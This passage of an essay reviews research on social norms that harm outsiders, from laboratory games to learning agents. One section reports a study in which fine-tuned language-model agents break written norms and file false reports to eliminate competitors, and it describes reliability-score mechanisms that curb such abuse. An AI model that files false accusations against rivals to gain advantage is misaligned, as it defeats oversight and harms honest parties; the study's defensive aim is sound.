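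In these experiments, the players' winnings came from the research budget. When both players profited from a match, a round cost the budget €8.56 on average, compared with an expected €1.16 if they had been honest. No other participant earned less as a result, so the players may have thought their lies did no real harm, or not thought about who paid at all. The results show that people will break a moral rule for a partner, but not whether they would do so if it took €7 from another person.

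Outside the laboratory, those harmed by a group's cooperation are often people, though they can be just as hard to see. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023) give the example of Volkswagen, whose senior managers knowingly ignored a fraudulent method of making the cars' emissions appear lower. The victims included anyone who breathed the exhaust, most of whom the managers would never meet.

### From choices to norms

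Most of these experiments measured what people chose in short games with strangers. To show that a player was following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, researchers would also have to measure the player's expectations, because two players in role B can report the same number of matches for different reasons. One may believe his partner expects it, while the other wants the money.

The second half of *Give Everybody a Voice!* comes closer to a norm. After ten rounds, all seven players in a group voted on whether actors should contribute 0, 10 or 20 tokens in the next ten. The experimenters announced the result, then drew new roles at random. The recommendation wasn't binding, and nobody could punish an actor who ignored it, but every player learned what a majority thought the actors should do.

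When they voted, players each had a 4/7 chance of becoming an actor and a 3/7 chance of becoming a bystander. When contributions harmed bystanders, a player's expected payoff was 20 whatever the group recommended. For example, if every actor contributed 20, the expected payoff was 4/7 × 32 + 3/7 × 4 = 20. A voter who cared only about her expected earnings would have had no preference, while one who disliked unequal outcomes would have voted for a contribution of 0.

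Only one of the nine groups in the harmful condition recommended 20, compared with six of nine in each of the other conditions. Players who had just spent ten rounds as bystanders were much more likely to vote for 0 than former actors. Their old role didn't affect their next one, so it wasn't in their interest to vote differently. Experiencing the effects of the actors' choices seems to have changed what they thought actors ought to do.

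The actors then followed the recommendation closely enough for it to have an effect. The table shows the estimated change in an actor's average contribution from the first ten rounds to the ten rounds after the vote.

| Effect of contributions on bystanders | Change after the vote, in tokens | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | −2.7 | Yes |
| None | +3.1 | Yes |
| Benefit | +0.5 | No |

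Restarting a game can by itself revive cooperation, so Engel and Rockenbach also ran groups that restarted without voting. Contributions in these groups hardly rose, which suggests that the vote caused most of the increase among players who affected no bystanders. Engel and Rockenbach didn't run this check for groups that harmed or benefited bystanders.

In the first half, actors who could harm bystanders showed no restraint, although they already had the same information about what bystanders earned. They contributed less after everyone concerned voted on a recommendation, even though no one could have stopped them from contributing everything. Contributing less was also in each actor's own financial interest, which no doubt made the recommendation easier to follow. But as a group the actors gave up money, since they would have had 32 each if they had all contributed everything.

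Where contributions benefited bystanders, groups voted for high contributions and then failed to make them. If three actors contribute 20 and the fourth contributes nothing, the contributors earn 24 each, the free-rider earns 44, and each bystander earns 32 without contributing. For every point by which bystanders out-earned an actor in one round, she gave about 0.24 tokens less in the next, relative to the recommended contribution. She may have voted for the norm because she might benefit from it, then resented it when she had to contribute. The loss to society was larger than in any other condition, because full contribution would have raised the seven players' total earnings from 140 to 236.

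The stakes were low. Ten points were worth 15 cents, so a harmed bystander would have lost only 24 cents a round even if all four actors had contributed everything. People might protect outsiders less if sparing them cost a month's income, or more if the outsiders stood to lose their homes.

The procedure also differs from how groups usually get norms that harm outsiders. Everyone affected had a vote, including future bystanders, and they voted before anyone knew their role. The workshop owners know they will be selling, not buying, and they don't ask the customers. An experiment closer to their case would let only the actors vote, after learning their roles, and would ask them what they expected of one another.

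Engel and Rockenbach warn against drawing direct conclusions for policy, since countries and towns have institutions and histories that their groups of seven did not. They hypothesize that joint decisions may need little enforcement when following them doesn't leave people worse off than others, but a good deal when it does. The second case includes the actors who could have helped bystanders, and workshop owners who treat their waste while the people downstream enjoy the clean river for free.

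## Does enforcement favour prosocial norms?

In the voting experiment, nobody could punish actors who ignored their group's recommendation to help bystanders. Giving people the power to punish will help society only if they use it to uphold good norms more than bad ones.

### Why punishment can stabilise almost any norm

The best-known reason for doubt comes from Boyd and Richerson (1992), *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, which argues that punishment can stabilise any behaviour, whether or not it is cooperative. The argument uses evolutionary game theory, which assumes that a behaviour spreads when it benefits individuals more than the alternatives do. A behaviour is stable if, once nearly everyone has adopted it, nobody does better by acting differently.

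For example, suppose the ten workshop owners in the invented town expect one another to wear heavy woollen hats at work in August. The hats benefit nobody, and wearing one is as unpleasant as losing 3 a month.

1. If each of the other nine owners snubs a bare-headed colleague, and each snub costs her 1, she saves 3 by leaving the hat at home and loses 9. She wears the hat.
2. Snubbing someone is also unpleasant for the person who does it, say by 0.5. An owner who wears her hat but never snubs anyone therefore does better than the owners who enforce the norm. If the others copy her, enforcement fades and the hats come off.
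3. Now suppose the owners also snub anyone who fails to snub an offender. The lenient owner saves 0.5 and loses 8, one for each owner who is neither her nor the offender. She joins in.
4. Once everyone wears a hat, there is hardly anyone to snub, so being ready to punish costs very little.

The second step is the problem Coleman illustrated with the mice and the cat. Henrich and Boyd (2001) write that even if punishers personally gain more than they lose by punishing, punishment may spread at first but can't become more than modestly common. Punishing those who don't punish solves this problem for any norm.

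In general, if compliance costs a member *c* and each of the other *n* − 1 members would impose a penalty *p* for not complying, she complies when (*n* − 1)*p* is greater than *c*. This condition doesn't depend on how the norm affects the group or outsiders. If the owners replaced the hats with treating their waste, holding their prices or avenging every insult, the same threats would work if they were large enough.

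The argument shows that a norm can last, but not that it will arise. If nobody wore a hat, a single owner who snubbed her nine colleagues would lose 4.5 and each of them would lose only 1, which isn't enough to make them put up with the heat. Groups could therefore be stuck with a bad norm or without a good one. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, reached a similar result with a model that combines several disciplines' accounts of how norms spread. In his model, altruism can be stable, but so can norms that lower both individual and group payoffs.

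Competition between groups might remove some of these norms. A town whose owners are overheated may lose business to neighbouring towns or start copying them. But competition favours whatever makes a group successful, so it works only against norms that harm members (a negative *M*). It would not remove the price norm, which enriches members at the expense of people who belong to no rival group.

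### Punishing people into a loss

Experiments are needed to tell whether people actually enforce harmful norms. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) notes that people seem to punish non-cooperators even in one-off encounters, where they can't expect to gain from it later. But in most laboratory games cooperation benefits the group, so these punishers look public-spirited.

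In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed the payoffs so that cooperation no longer helped the group. They put 232 students in Melbourne into groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, a player received 30 units of money and could pay up to 20 into a group account. In some groups, each of the four members got back 0.25 units for every unit paid in, so the group as a whole gained nothing. In others, each member got back 0.20 units, so the group lost a fifth of what was paid in.

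In half the groups, players could punish one another after seeing what everyone had paid in. Each penalty point cost the punisher 1 unit and the target 3. The experimenters shuffled the players' labels every round so that nobody could easily take revenge for an earlier penalty.

| Return to each member per unit | Effect of one unit on the contributor | Effect on the whole group | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
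|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.20 | −0.80 | −0.20 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Both increases were statistically significant. Without punishment, contributions started fairly high and decayed, much as they do in ordinary public goods games. With punishment, they settled at a higher level, though still far below the maximum of 20. Of the players who could punish, 72% did so at least once. Players who had contributed more than their co-players' average imposed most of the penalties, and those who had contributed less received most of them.

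Abbink and colleagues report that in the groups that lost money on every contribution, players who could punish earned 10.8 units less over the whole game. This equals the loss expected from their extra contributions (2.7 more units in each of 20 rounds, at a loss of 0.2 per unit), so it seems to leave out the cost of the penalties, which was probably larger. Punishment in these groups averaged 39 over the first 19 rounds. If that average counts penalty points, each of which destroyed 4 units, the penalties cost another 39 units per player. A few very punitive groups pull the average up, and in the median group the cost would be 12 units per player. For comparison, each player received 600 units over the game.

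A second experiment tested whether a norm lay behind the penalties. Another 115 people read the instructions for the losing version and rated how appropriate each possible contribution was. They earned a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen item matched the most common rating, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others believed. Such beliefs are close to what Bicchieri calls normative expectations. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although any contribution left the group worse off.

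Some of these people also saw the first 19 rounds of a real game before rating the last one. Among the 30 who saw games with penalties, those who saw more punishment more strongly condemned contributing nothing (rank correlation about 0.67). With so few people this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that punishment shows people what a group expects, as well as making them comply. Abbink and colleagues accept that they can't rule out another explanation, that some players had a private moral commitment to contributing and would have kept it whatever others thought.

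If the players made a mistake, it was an understandable one, because paying in is a costly act that benefits others and so meets several of the definitions of prosocial behaviour. Someone who pays in a unit loses 0.80, and the other three members gain 0.60 between them. A person who pays nothing while others pay looks like a free-rider. Abbink and colleagues suggest that the players were applying a familiar norm of fairness or generosity to a game in which following it did harm. Norms that people enforce informally have to be simple, and "pay your share" is much simpler than a rule that depends on the rate of return.

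Other evidence suggests that people don't enforce just any pattern they see around them. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* found that punishers in economic games mainly target defectors. This limits how far Boyd and Richerson's claim that punishment can stabilise cooperation or "anything else" applies to people, but perhaps less than one would hope, because a workshop owner who cuts her price also looks like a defector to the other owners.

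The losing game differs from the price norm because it had no outsiders, and the norm's enforcers were among those who lost money. In the notation used for the invented town, *M* was negative and *O* was zero, whereas the price norm has a positive *M* and a negative *O*, so its members have less reason to give it up. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people will use punishment to make one another harm outsiders. But enforcement failed to screen out a norm that cost the enforcers money, so it seems unlikely to reliably screen out norms that benefit them at outsiders' expense.

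One objection is that an anonymous game removes the benefits wasteful norms might have. Economists consider holiday gifts inefficient, for example, because people often receive things they wouldn't have bought. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* suggests that following such a norm may strengthen relationships and lead to later benefits through trust. If so, gift-giving may have a positive *M* after all. Players in an anonymous game could hardly have gained this kind of benefit, because they never learned one another's names.

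### When rivals can accuse each other

The players in Melbourne mostly punished people who had broken the norm as the players understood it. Whether punishment falls on norm-breakers depends on what punishers know and want. In *The cost of noise*, players saw one another's contributions with random errors. At the highest level of error, players spent an average of 0.93 units, up from 0.42, on punishing people who had in fact contributed more than they had.

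Competition can also lead people to punish for reasons other than enforcing a norm. In *Punishment as a Means of Competition* (Paál and Bereczkei, 2015), 80 people played a strongly competitive public goods game. Players punished each other to improve their own rank, and a player's contribution had no significant effect on the punishment she received. Contributions fell steadily even though players could punish.

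Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found the same problem among language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to decide what to do. They built three simulated settings, each with written norms adapted from a real policy:

- In the marketing setting, agents advertise products and compete for the votes of 64 simulated users. The norms come from Meta's advertising policies and prohibit deceptive claims, for example.
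- In the chatbot setting, two agents answer the same request and a panel of simulated users picks the better answer. The norms come from OpenAI's policies and cover matters such as privacy and harmful content.
- In the fishery, agents share a lake of 3,000 fish that regrows between rounds. The norms come from a code of conduct issued by the United Nations' food agency and call for sustainable catches and honest reporting.

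Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds. An agent could report another for breaking a norm, and under the simplest mechanism any report removed its target, which then earned nothing more. Half the agents were meant to misbehave. In the main version, Ye and Steinhardt made them do so by fine-tuning (further training) a model on examples of bad advice and insecure computer code that had nothing to do with advertising, fishing or reports. The well-behaved agents received the same amount of training on good advice and secure code.

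The badly trained agents broke the norms much more often, and in the marketing and chatbot settings they also filed many false reports. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it would report a rival because their products competed directly and eliminating competition is always good. The mechanism removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. Ye and Steinhardt got similar results with a different underlying model. They found more false reports when they increased the training examples from 10,000 to 20,000, but no clear difference when they added competitors.

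In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to what an agent gains by removing a rival. An advertiser gains about as much from removing an honest competitor as a dishonest one, since either could attract its users. A fisher loses most from competitors who overfish, because they deplete the shared stock. Reporting the real violators therefore served the agents' own interests.

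This explanation is an interpretation. In the samples of transcripts that Ye and Steinhardt used to check their method, their automated judge flagged similar shares of agents in both settings, 55% in the fishery and 56% among the chatbots, yet false reports were a serious problem only among the chatbots. These figures don't support the simpler explanation that violators were so common in the fishery that even careless reports tended to hit them.

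The accuracy of reports also depended on the agents' instructions. Ye and Steinhardt created another set of misbehaving agents by telling a model to win at all costs, without mentioning reports. In the fishery, these agents accused others indiscriminately, and the mechanism removed most of the agents within three rounds. So the shared lake gave selfish agents a reason to report accurately, but some agents didn't act on it.

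### Keeping score of the accusers

An obvious improvement is to check reports before acting on them. Ye and Steinhardt had a small, cheap language model do this by looking at the accused agent's recent actions but not its private reasoning. Checking helped, but an agent whose report failed the check could file another in the next round. Removing any agent whose report failed prevented this, but it also removed honest agents that had made one mistake.

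Their better mechanisms keep a reliability score for each agent. If the checker has upheld *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, its score is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent therefore starts with a score of 2/3. When an agent reports another, its score counts toward the target's total, and the checker looks at the case only when that total reaches 2/3. A single report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with one rejected report and none upheld drops to 1/2 and needs another agent to support its next report.

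This version has a loophole. An agent can stay above 2/3 indefinitely by mixing its lies with true reports, as long as fewer than a third of its reports are false. Ye and Steinhardt close the loophole by making each false report count for more than the last. The first counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on, so that the score becomes

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3*f*(*f* + 1)/2)

Under the second formula, an agent needs 6 true reports to get back to 2/3 after one false report, instead of 2 under the first. After three false reports, it needs 36 instead of 6. An agent that files 300 reports could include 100 false ones under the first formula without ever falling below 2/3, but only 9 under the second.

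Ye and Steinhardt report that their best mechanism caught the same share of violators as the simplest one but removed compliant agents at half the rate. The table gives their results for the fine-tuned agents. The scores compare the removal of violators with the removal of compliant agents over the whole simulation. Random removal would score 1, and higher is better.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
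|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove the reporter if the report fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability scores | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability scores with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing failed reporters did worse than chance among the chatbots. But when Ye and Steinhardt told agents to abuse the reports, it scored 6.83 in that setting, against 1.83 for escalating penalties, because it quickly removed the liars. Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of misbehaviour, so they are the safer choice for someone who doesn't know what kind of agents to expect.

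I would be more cautious about using them in a system that runs for years.

A single honest mistake brings a small penalty, but the penalties for honest mistakes escalate too. A reporter who is right nine times out of ten would be at exactly 2/3 after 20 reports and about 0.36 after 100. At that point, it would need a second reporter's support to get a case checked. The simulations were too short to show whether this matters.

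### Who wrote the rules?

The norms in these simulations came from Ye and Steinhardt, who based them on norms written by companies and a United Nations agency, rather than from the agents developing or voting on them. This is probably why the norms partly protect people outside the group of competing agents, such as users who might believe a false advertisement or someone whose private data a chatbot might reveal. Competing advertisers would have had little reason to adopt a rule against deceiving users, since deception can win votes.

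A rule from outside the group still protects only the people its makers had in mind. A company that runs an advertising platform, for example, has commercial reasons to keep its users' trust but may care less about people who never visit the platform. The fishery's norms also serve the fishers themselves, who will have nothing to catch if the stock collapses. Ye and Steinhardt measured how well their mechanisms removed violators, but not whether users or fish were better off as a result.

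The reliability formula doesn't depend on what the norms require. If the written norms forbade sellers from undercutting rivals, the checker would uphold reports against sellers who did, and agents that reported them accurately would keep their high scores. Ye and Steinhardt didn't test this, but it follows from how the mechanism works. Better enforcement makes a norm more effective, which is good or bad for society depending on the norm.

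### Revising a bad norm

If enforcement won't remove bad norms, people need another way to change them. Ajmeri and colleagues propose revising norms that conflict with the values of the people who live under them. They study sociotechnical systems, in which people and organisations act through software agents, and they treat each person or organisation and its agent as one actor.

A system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms align with the values of its member actors. An actor can then follow the norms and its own values at the same time. When the two conflict, there are two ways to bring them back together:

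- Norm revision works from the top down. The organisation that governs the system changes, adds or drops a norm.
- Value reflection works from the bottom up. An actor reconsiders how much weight it gives to its different values, or becomes aware of a value it hadn't noticed.

The organisation needs evidence of a conflict to know when to do either. One violation may mean nothing, but a pattern of violations, open challenges to a norm or falling trust in the organisation would suggest that something is wrong. Ajmeri and colleagues want to combine such signs into numerical indices of misalignment, which would help to identify the norm responsible. The organisation would then generate possible changes and choose among them by a procedure that takes account of members' differing values. It would also have to time the changes well, because norms become irrelevant if they change too slowly and people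 can't coordinate if they change too fast.

The paper sets out a research agenda with six open challenges and reports no experiments. It appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas. Nobody yet knows how to measure the proposed indices or how large a conflict should trigger a revision.

The proposal could still help with norms that harm their own members, especially when people privately dislike a norm but assume that everyone else approves. If most of the players in Melbourne would have preferred to keep their money, a survey of their values could have shown this. But if they sincerely believed that everyone ought to contribute, the norm already matched their values, and the group would have gone on losing money in equilibrium.

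Outsiders can expect less benefit, because the definition of equilibrium includes only members' values. Suppose all ten workshop owners value loyalty to colleagues and a steady income. The norm against undercutting fits both values, so the town's workshops are in equilibrium even though customers lose £1,200 a month.

Moving towards equilibrium can even make things worse for customers. Suppose the two new owners consider the price norm unfair because they lose business under it. An index that measures the share of owners whose values conflict with the norm would be 20%. The other eight could raise prices a little further and share the proceeds with the newcomers. If that satisfied the newcomers, the index would drop to zero, and customers would pay more than before. Value reflection could have a similar effect if an owner who felt bad about her customers came to care less about them.

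Members' values can also benefit outsiders. If several owners care about treating customers fairly, the price norm conflicts with their values, and the index will reflect that conflict. Ajmeri and colleagues also recognise that new regulations can change a system's norms from outside. In both cases, though, customers depend on someone else to protect their interests.

Customers also can't easily send the signals that the indices would track. An owner can show that she objects to the price norm by breaking it, but the norm requires nothing of customers, so they can't break it. To include them, the organisation would have to measure their losses and count those losses even when every member is content.

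## Can learning agents acquire norms that weigh others' welfare?

Unlike the reformers in the invented town, a programmer can write someone else's welfare into the quantity that a software agent tries to maximise. If the agent learns by reinforcement, meaning trial and error guided by numerical rewards, it may settle into norms that take that person into account. Much of the research on this builds on a formula that two economists devised to explain how people behave in laboratory games.

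### Inequity aversion

People in experiments often refuse unfair offers and pay to punish free-riders, yet in competitive markets they behave as if they cared only about their own earnings. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, argued that one assumption could explain both patterns. Some people are inequity averse, which means they will give up money to make outcomes more equal. If *n* players receive payoffs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the utility of player *i* is

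*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − α/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over all the other players *j*. The number α measures how much she dislikes being behind, and β how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no greater than α, because people usually mind being behind more.

A player with a β of 0.5 who is ahead of one other player is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to him. If she is behind and has an α of 4, she will give up a dollar to make him lose $1.25. So an inequity-averse player doesn't always want others to do well. She also compares others only with herself, so she doesn't mind how unequal they are among themselves.

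In the invented town, whether guilt supports or undermines the price norm depends on whom people compare themselves with. Fehr and Schmidt call the choice of comparison group an empirical question, and for laboratory games they assume it is the other players.

Suppose two furniture makers earn 20 each at an agreed price. If one undercuts the other, she earns 24 and he earns 14. If she compares herself only with him, undercutting is worth 24 − 10β to her, where β is the strength of her guilt about being better off, so she keeps to the price whenever β is above 0.4. Suppose she also compares herself with their customers, treated as a single party that has 8 at the agreed price and 14 after the cut. Keeping to the price is then worth 20 − 6β and undercutting is still worth 24 − 10β, so she undercuts at any β below 1, including values that previously sustained the cartel.

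The formula also leaves out why people are ahead or behind. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews later research on how merit, luck and equality of opportunity affect people's preferences about who gets what.

### Envy and guilt in learning agents

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) brought the formula into reinforcement learning to study why people manage shared resources better than selfish learning programs do. The original formula suits games in which everyone's payoff arrives at once. In their games, rewards arrive at different times, so each agent compares running totals of recent rewards, with older rewards counting for less. They call the α term envy and the β term guilt, but note that this simplifies both emotions.

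Five agents played two games on a grid, and in both they earned 1 for each apple they collected.

- In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Each agent would rather stay among the apples while others clean.
- In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain nearby, and never grow back in a patch that agents have stripped bare. Each agent gains by picking quickly.

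Agents could also fine one another, with the punisher losing 1 and the target losing 50. Purely selfish agents did badly in both games.

Guilt helped most in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned and the group collected far more apples. An agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning lets apples grow for others to eat. Envy didn't help there, since fining someone doesn't clear waste.

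In Harvest, the results were roughly the reverse. Guilt brought only a small improvement, but a single envious agent among the five could keep the orchard productive by fining those who picked too much. The agents lost much of their income to these fines, though they were still better off than selfish agents.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra reward or penalty, the benefit disappeared. Selfish agents have trouble connecting an apple picked now with a bare orchard later, whereas an agent that dislikes inequality receives a penalty at about the time someone overpicks.

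But envy also led agents to harm others. In a two-player test, one agent had twice as many apples as the other, which could press a button to take away those not yet eaten. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples. A designer who includes others' welfare in an agent's reward should therefore check whether it raises or lowers that reward.

Hughes and colleagues studied cooperation but did not measure what the agents expected of one another, so their results don't show that a norm formed in Bicchieri's sense. A few years later, Mashayekhi and colleagues built a system that represents norms explicitly.

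### How a right of way forms

Cha, the framework behind the simulated crossing, uses guilt but not envy. The cars begin by learning which car goes first from the payoffs below, which a car receives when it meets another. A tick is the time a car takes to move one cell, and *d* is the number of ticks the car has already waited.

| | Other car goes | Other car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | −6 (collision) | +5 |
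| **Car stops** | −*d*^1.1, but never below −6 | −*d*^1.1, but never below −6 |

A car's penalty for stopping is 1 after a one-tick wait and about 4.6 after four ticks. By the sixth tick it has reached its limit, which equals the penalty for a collision.

Until then, each car does best to go when the other stops and stop when the other goes. This makes the problem easier than the one at the crossing with full exits, where nosing in always saved a driver time. Once the cars on one road usually go, those on the other road have a selfish reason to stop, so the right of way needs little enforcement.

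After each encounter, a car updates its score for the action it took:

new score = 0.8 × old score + 0.2 × latest payoff

Scores start at 0. If the other car stops every time, the score for going rises to 1, then 1.8, then 2.44, and approaches 5. The chance that the car acts at random instead of following its rule is *e*^(−0.05*m*) after *m* encounters of the same kind, or about 61% after ten and 8% after fifty.

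Mashayekhi and colleagues then made traffic 30% heavier on the north–south road. Collisions became much rarer after about 20,000 ticks, and the scores had settled by 25,000. East–west cars had learned to stop and north–south cars to go. When the researchers reversed the imbalance at tick 44,000, the cars replaced this norm with the opposite one within about 6,000 ticks.

Giving way to the busier road keeps the average delay low, but it makes the smaller group wait. The cars can't learn to correct this from experience, because they pass their scores only to newcomers heading in the same direction. A northbound car inherits what other northbound cars gained by going, but not how much they delayed cars on the other road.

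### How guilt overrides it

That cost enters through guilt. Let *f*ᵢ be the total cost that car *i* has paid so far and *f*ⱼ the total for the car it meets, both written as positive amounts. The guilt of car *i* is

δ = −β × max(*f*ⱼ − *f*ᵢ − *c*, 0)

where β is the weight of guilt and *c* is the difference in cost that a car tolerates before guilt begins. Unlike the formula from Fehr and Schmidt, this one has no envy term and compares a car with only one other.

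For example, suppose β is 0.5 and *c* is 4, as in the simulation. A northbound car that has lost nothing meets an eastbound car that has lost 6 by waiting, so the northbound car's guilt is −0.5 × (6 − 0 − 4) = −1. Suppose it scores 5 for going and −0.5 for yielding.

1. The car compares its two scores. Going is ahead, so it uses its right of way.
2. It adds the guilt to its score for going, which drops to 4.
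3. In similar encounters, the score drops to 3, 2, 1 and 0. At the sixth encounter it is still above −0.5, so the car goes again and the score drops to −1.
4. At the seventh encounter yielding has the higher score, and the car lets the other through.

With a β of 1, the car would yield at the fourth encounter. The weight affects how soon a car learns to yield, and the threshold affects which cars it yields to. If total costs follow the same formula as the payoff for stopping, a car that has waited three ticks has a cost of about 3.3 and never causes guilt. The maximum cost is 6, so the guilt of −1 in the example is the strongest possible with these settings.

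Mashayekhi and colleagues switched guilt on at tick 40,000, after the right of way had settled, because otherwise the system might never have stabilised. By about tick 51,000, southbound cars had learned to yield. A single car crosses the grid in about 20 ticks and is unlikely to have seven such encounters in that time, so the habit presumably built up as cars passed on their scores.

The designers gave each car a guilt term, which makes it yield to a car that has waited much longer. No other car expects it to yield or penalises it for refusing, so this behaviour is not a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

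### What changed at the crossing

Mashayekhi and colleagues measured the effect of guilt by comparing Cha with Cha Neutral, the same system without the guilt term. They averaged the results over 1,000 trials. The table shows how many cars had long delays.

| Delay | Without guilt | With guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ticks | 1,917 | 2,117 |
| 5 ticks | 948 | 973 |
| 6 ticks | 650 | 425 |
| All three | 3,515 | 3,515 |

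Guilt reduced the number of cars with the longest delay by 225, or 35%. Such delays were already rare. The paper's percentiles imply that, without guilt, between 0.1% and 0.3% of cars waited six ticks, and 99% waited three or fewer.

The longest delay was six ticks with or without guilt, so Cha does not strictly promote maximin, the standard that looks only at the worst-off party, although Mashayekhi and colleagues conclude that it does. Cha does better by a related standard, often called leximin, which breaks such ties by looking at the next worst-off party, and so on, because fewer cars share the worst outcome. Leximin seems closer to what most people would want from a fair crossing.

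They also say that guilt improved the mean delay, because the cars in the table waited 425 fewer ticks in total, a reduction of 2.6%. But that total leaves out delays of under four ticks, which include the wait of a car that yields when it could have driven straight through. The cars in the table could therefore have saved less time than was lost by the cars that let them pass.

Inequality appeared to rise among the cars with the longest delays, because with guilt some of them waited less and none waited longer. In the group that the paper labels the 99.9th percentile, all cars waited six ticks without guilt, while some waited only five with it. The group's Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone fares the same, therefore rose from practically 0 to 0.11. In the three broader groups, the coefficient fell slightly.

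The paper's largest differences are in travel time. With no delays, a car would cross the grid in 19 ticks. The mean was 19.98 for Cha, 22.65 for Silk (an earlier framework in which a central component recommends norms) and 24.53 for traffic lights that respond to arriving cars. We can't tell from these comparisons what guilt contributed, because the systems differ in many other ways. For instance, Silk gives no penalty for stopping, however long a car has waited, and the lights could stay green for one road as long as cars kept arriving. The travel times are better evidence that cars can coordinate well without a central authority.

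These results include only delays to cars. The simulation had no pedestrians or residents, so it could not show whether a norm that helped cars harmed either group.

### Whose welfare enters the reward?

Some of the same researchers and their colleagues have since tried other ways of making agents considerate. *Fleur* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) weights a partner's payoff against the agent's own. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024) rewards agents for helping whoever is worst off. *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) describes PriENE, a method that combines several ethical principles.

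| Source | What modifies the agent's own payoff | Whose welfare enters |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Being ahead of or behind others | The other four players |
| Mashayekhi and colleagues | Guilt about a much larger cost | The one car it is about to meet |
| Tzeng and colleagues | The partner's payoff, with a plus or minus sign | The one partner it is paired with |
| Woodgate and colleagues | Whether the lowest well-being rises | Whichever of the four agents is worst off |
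| Woodgate and Ajmeri | Changes in the total, the minimum and equality | All living agents |

Fleur uses a psychological measure called social value orientation, which describes how much a person cares about her own outcomes and other people's. It treats the two weights as an angle θ, so that an agent's reward is

own payoff × cos θ + partner's payoff × sin θ

An altruistic agent has an angle of 90°, a prosocial agent 45°, a selfish agent 0° and a competitive agent −45°. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) describes the earlier work behind these angles as redefining self-interest to include a broader group. In the version the paper presents, the "others" are the rest of that group.

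In Fleur's simulation, 40 agents met in pairs during a pandemic and decided whether to wear masks. When an infected agent meets a healthy one, wearing a mask does nothing for its own health but changes its partner's payoff from −1 to 1. A selfish agent ignores this benefit and may follow its own preference about masks, which is worth 0.5. For a prosocial agent, the partner's benefit makes wearing a mask worth about 1.4 more than going without, so it wears one even if it would prefer not to. A competitive agent gains by exposing its partner.

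After training, agents followed the mask norm 70% of the time in prosocial and altruistic societies, 65% in selfish ones and 54% in competitive ones. Most of the compliance evidently didn't depend on concern for others, since masks also protect healthy wearers and every agent received small rewards for following the norm. Tzeng and colleagues compared each society only with a mixed one, so they don't report whether the five-point gap between prosocial and selfish societies is statistically significant. Concern for others also led more agents to act against their own preferences, with 32% of prosocial agents doing so compared with 27% of selfish ones.

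The paper's title refers to norm emergence, but the agents knew the mask norm from the start, so the experiment concerns compliance. The payoffs count only effects on the two partners, although a real infection can spread to people neither of them meets.

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri object to approaches that learn norms from what agents already do or prefer. If existing behaviour is unjust, they argue, agents that copy it will reproduce the injustice, because what a society does isn't necessarily what it ought to do. They instead build in an ethical principle, maximin. This avoids copying bad norms, but the designer still has to choose the principle and decide whom it covers.

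The four agents gather berries, eat them to stay alive and can throw them to one another. In one version, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others. An agent's well-being is roughly the number of days it can survive on its health and stored berries. An agent receives an extra reward of 0.4 when it raises the lowest well-being in the group, and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't.

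The agents learned rules such as throwing a berry when they are healthy, have a medium supply and see that a neighbour is doing badly. Under this rule, an agent responds to another's need, so the rule meets the guidance definition of a prosocial norm. In the allotment version, the agents had the following average results compared with ordinary learning agents.

| | Ordinary agents | Maximin agents | Significant at 1%? |
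|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | Yes |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | Yes |
| Inequality of well-being (Gini) | 0.20 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | No |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | No |

Helping the worst-off agent did not reduce the group's total here, but the maximin term may not fully explain this result. Woodgate and colleagues gave the maximin agents 0.8 instead of 1 for finding or eating a berry, so that they would not receive more reward overall. Both kinds of agent received 0.5 for throwing a berry, so throwing was relatively more attractive to the maximin agents even before the extra 0.4. A third group with the lower rewards and no maximin term would have separated the two effects.

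It is also unclear whether the throwing rule is a norm. Woodgate and colleagues count a behaviour as a norm once 90% of agents adopt it, which in a group of four means all of them. Each agent rewards and penalises only itself, and the researchers didn't test whether an agent would still throw berries to a needy neighbour if it expected the others to stop.

### When the principle and the outcome differ

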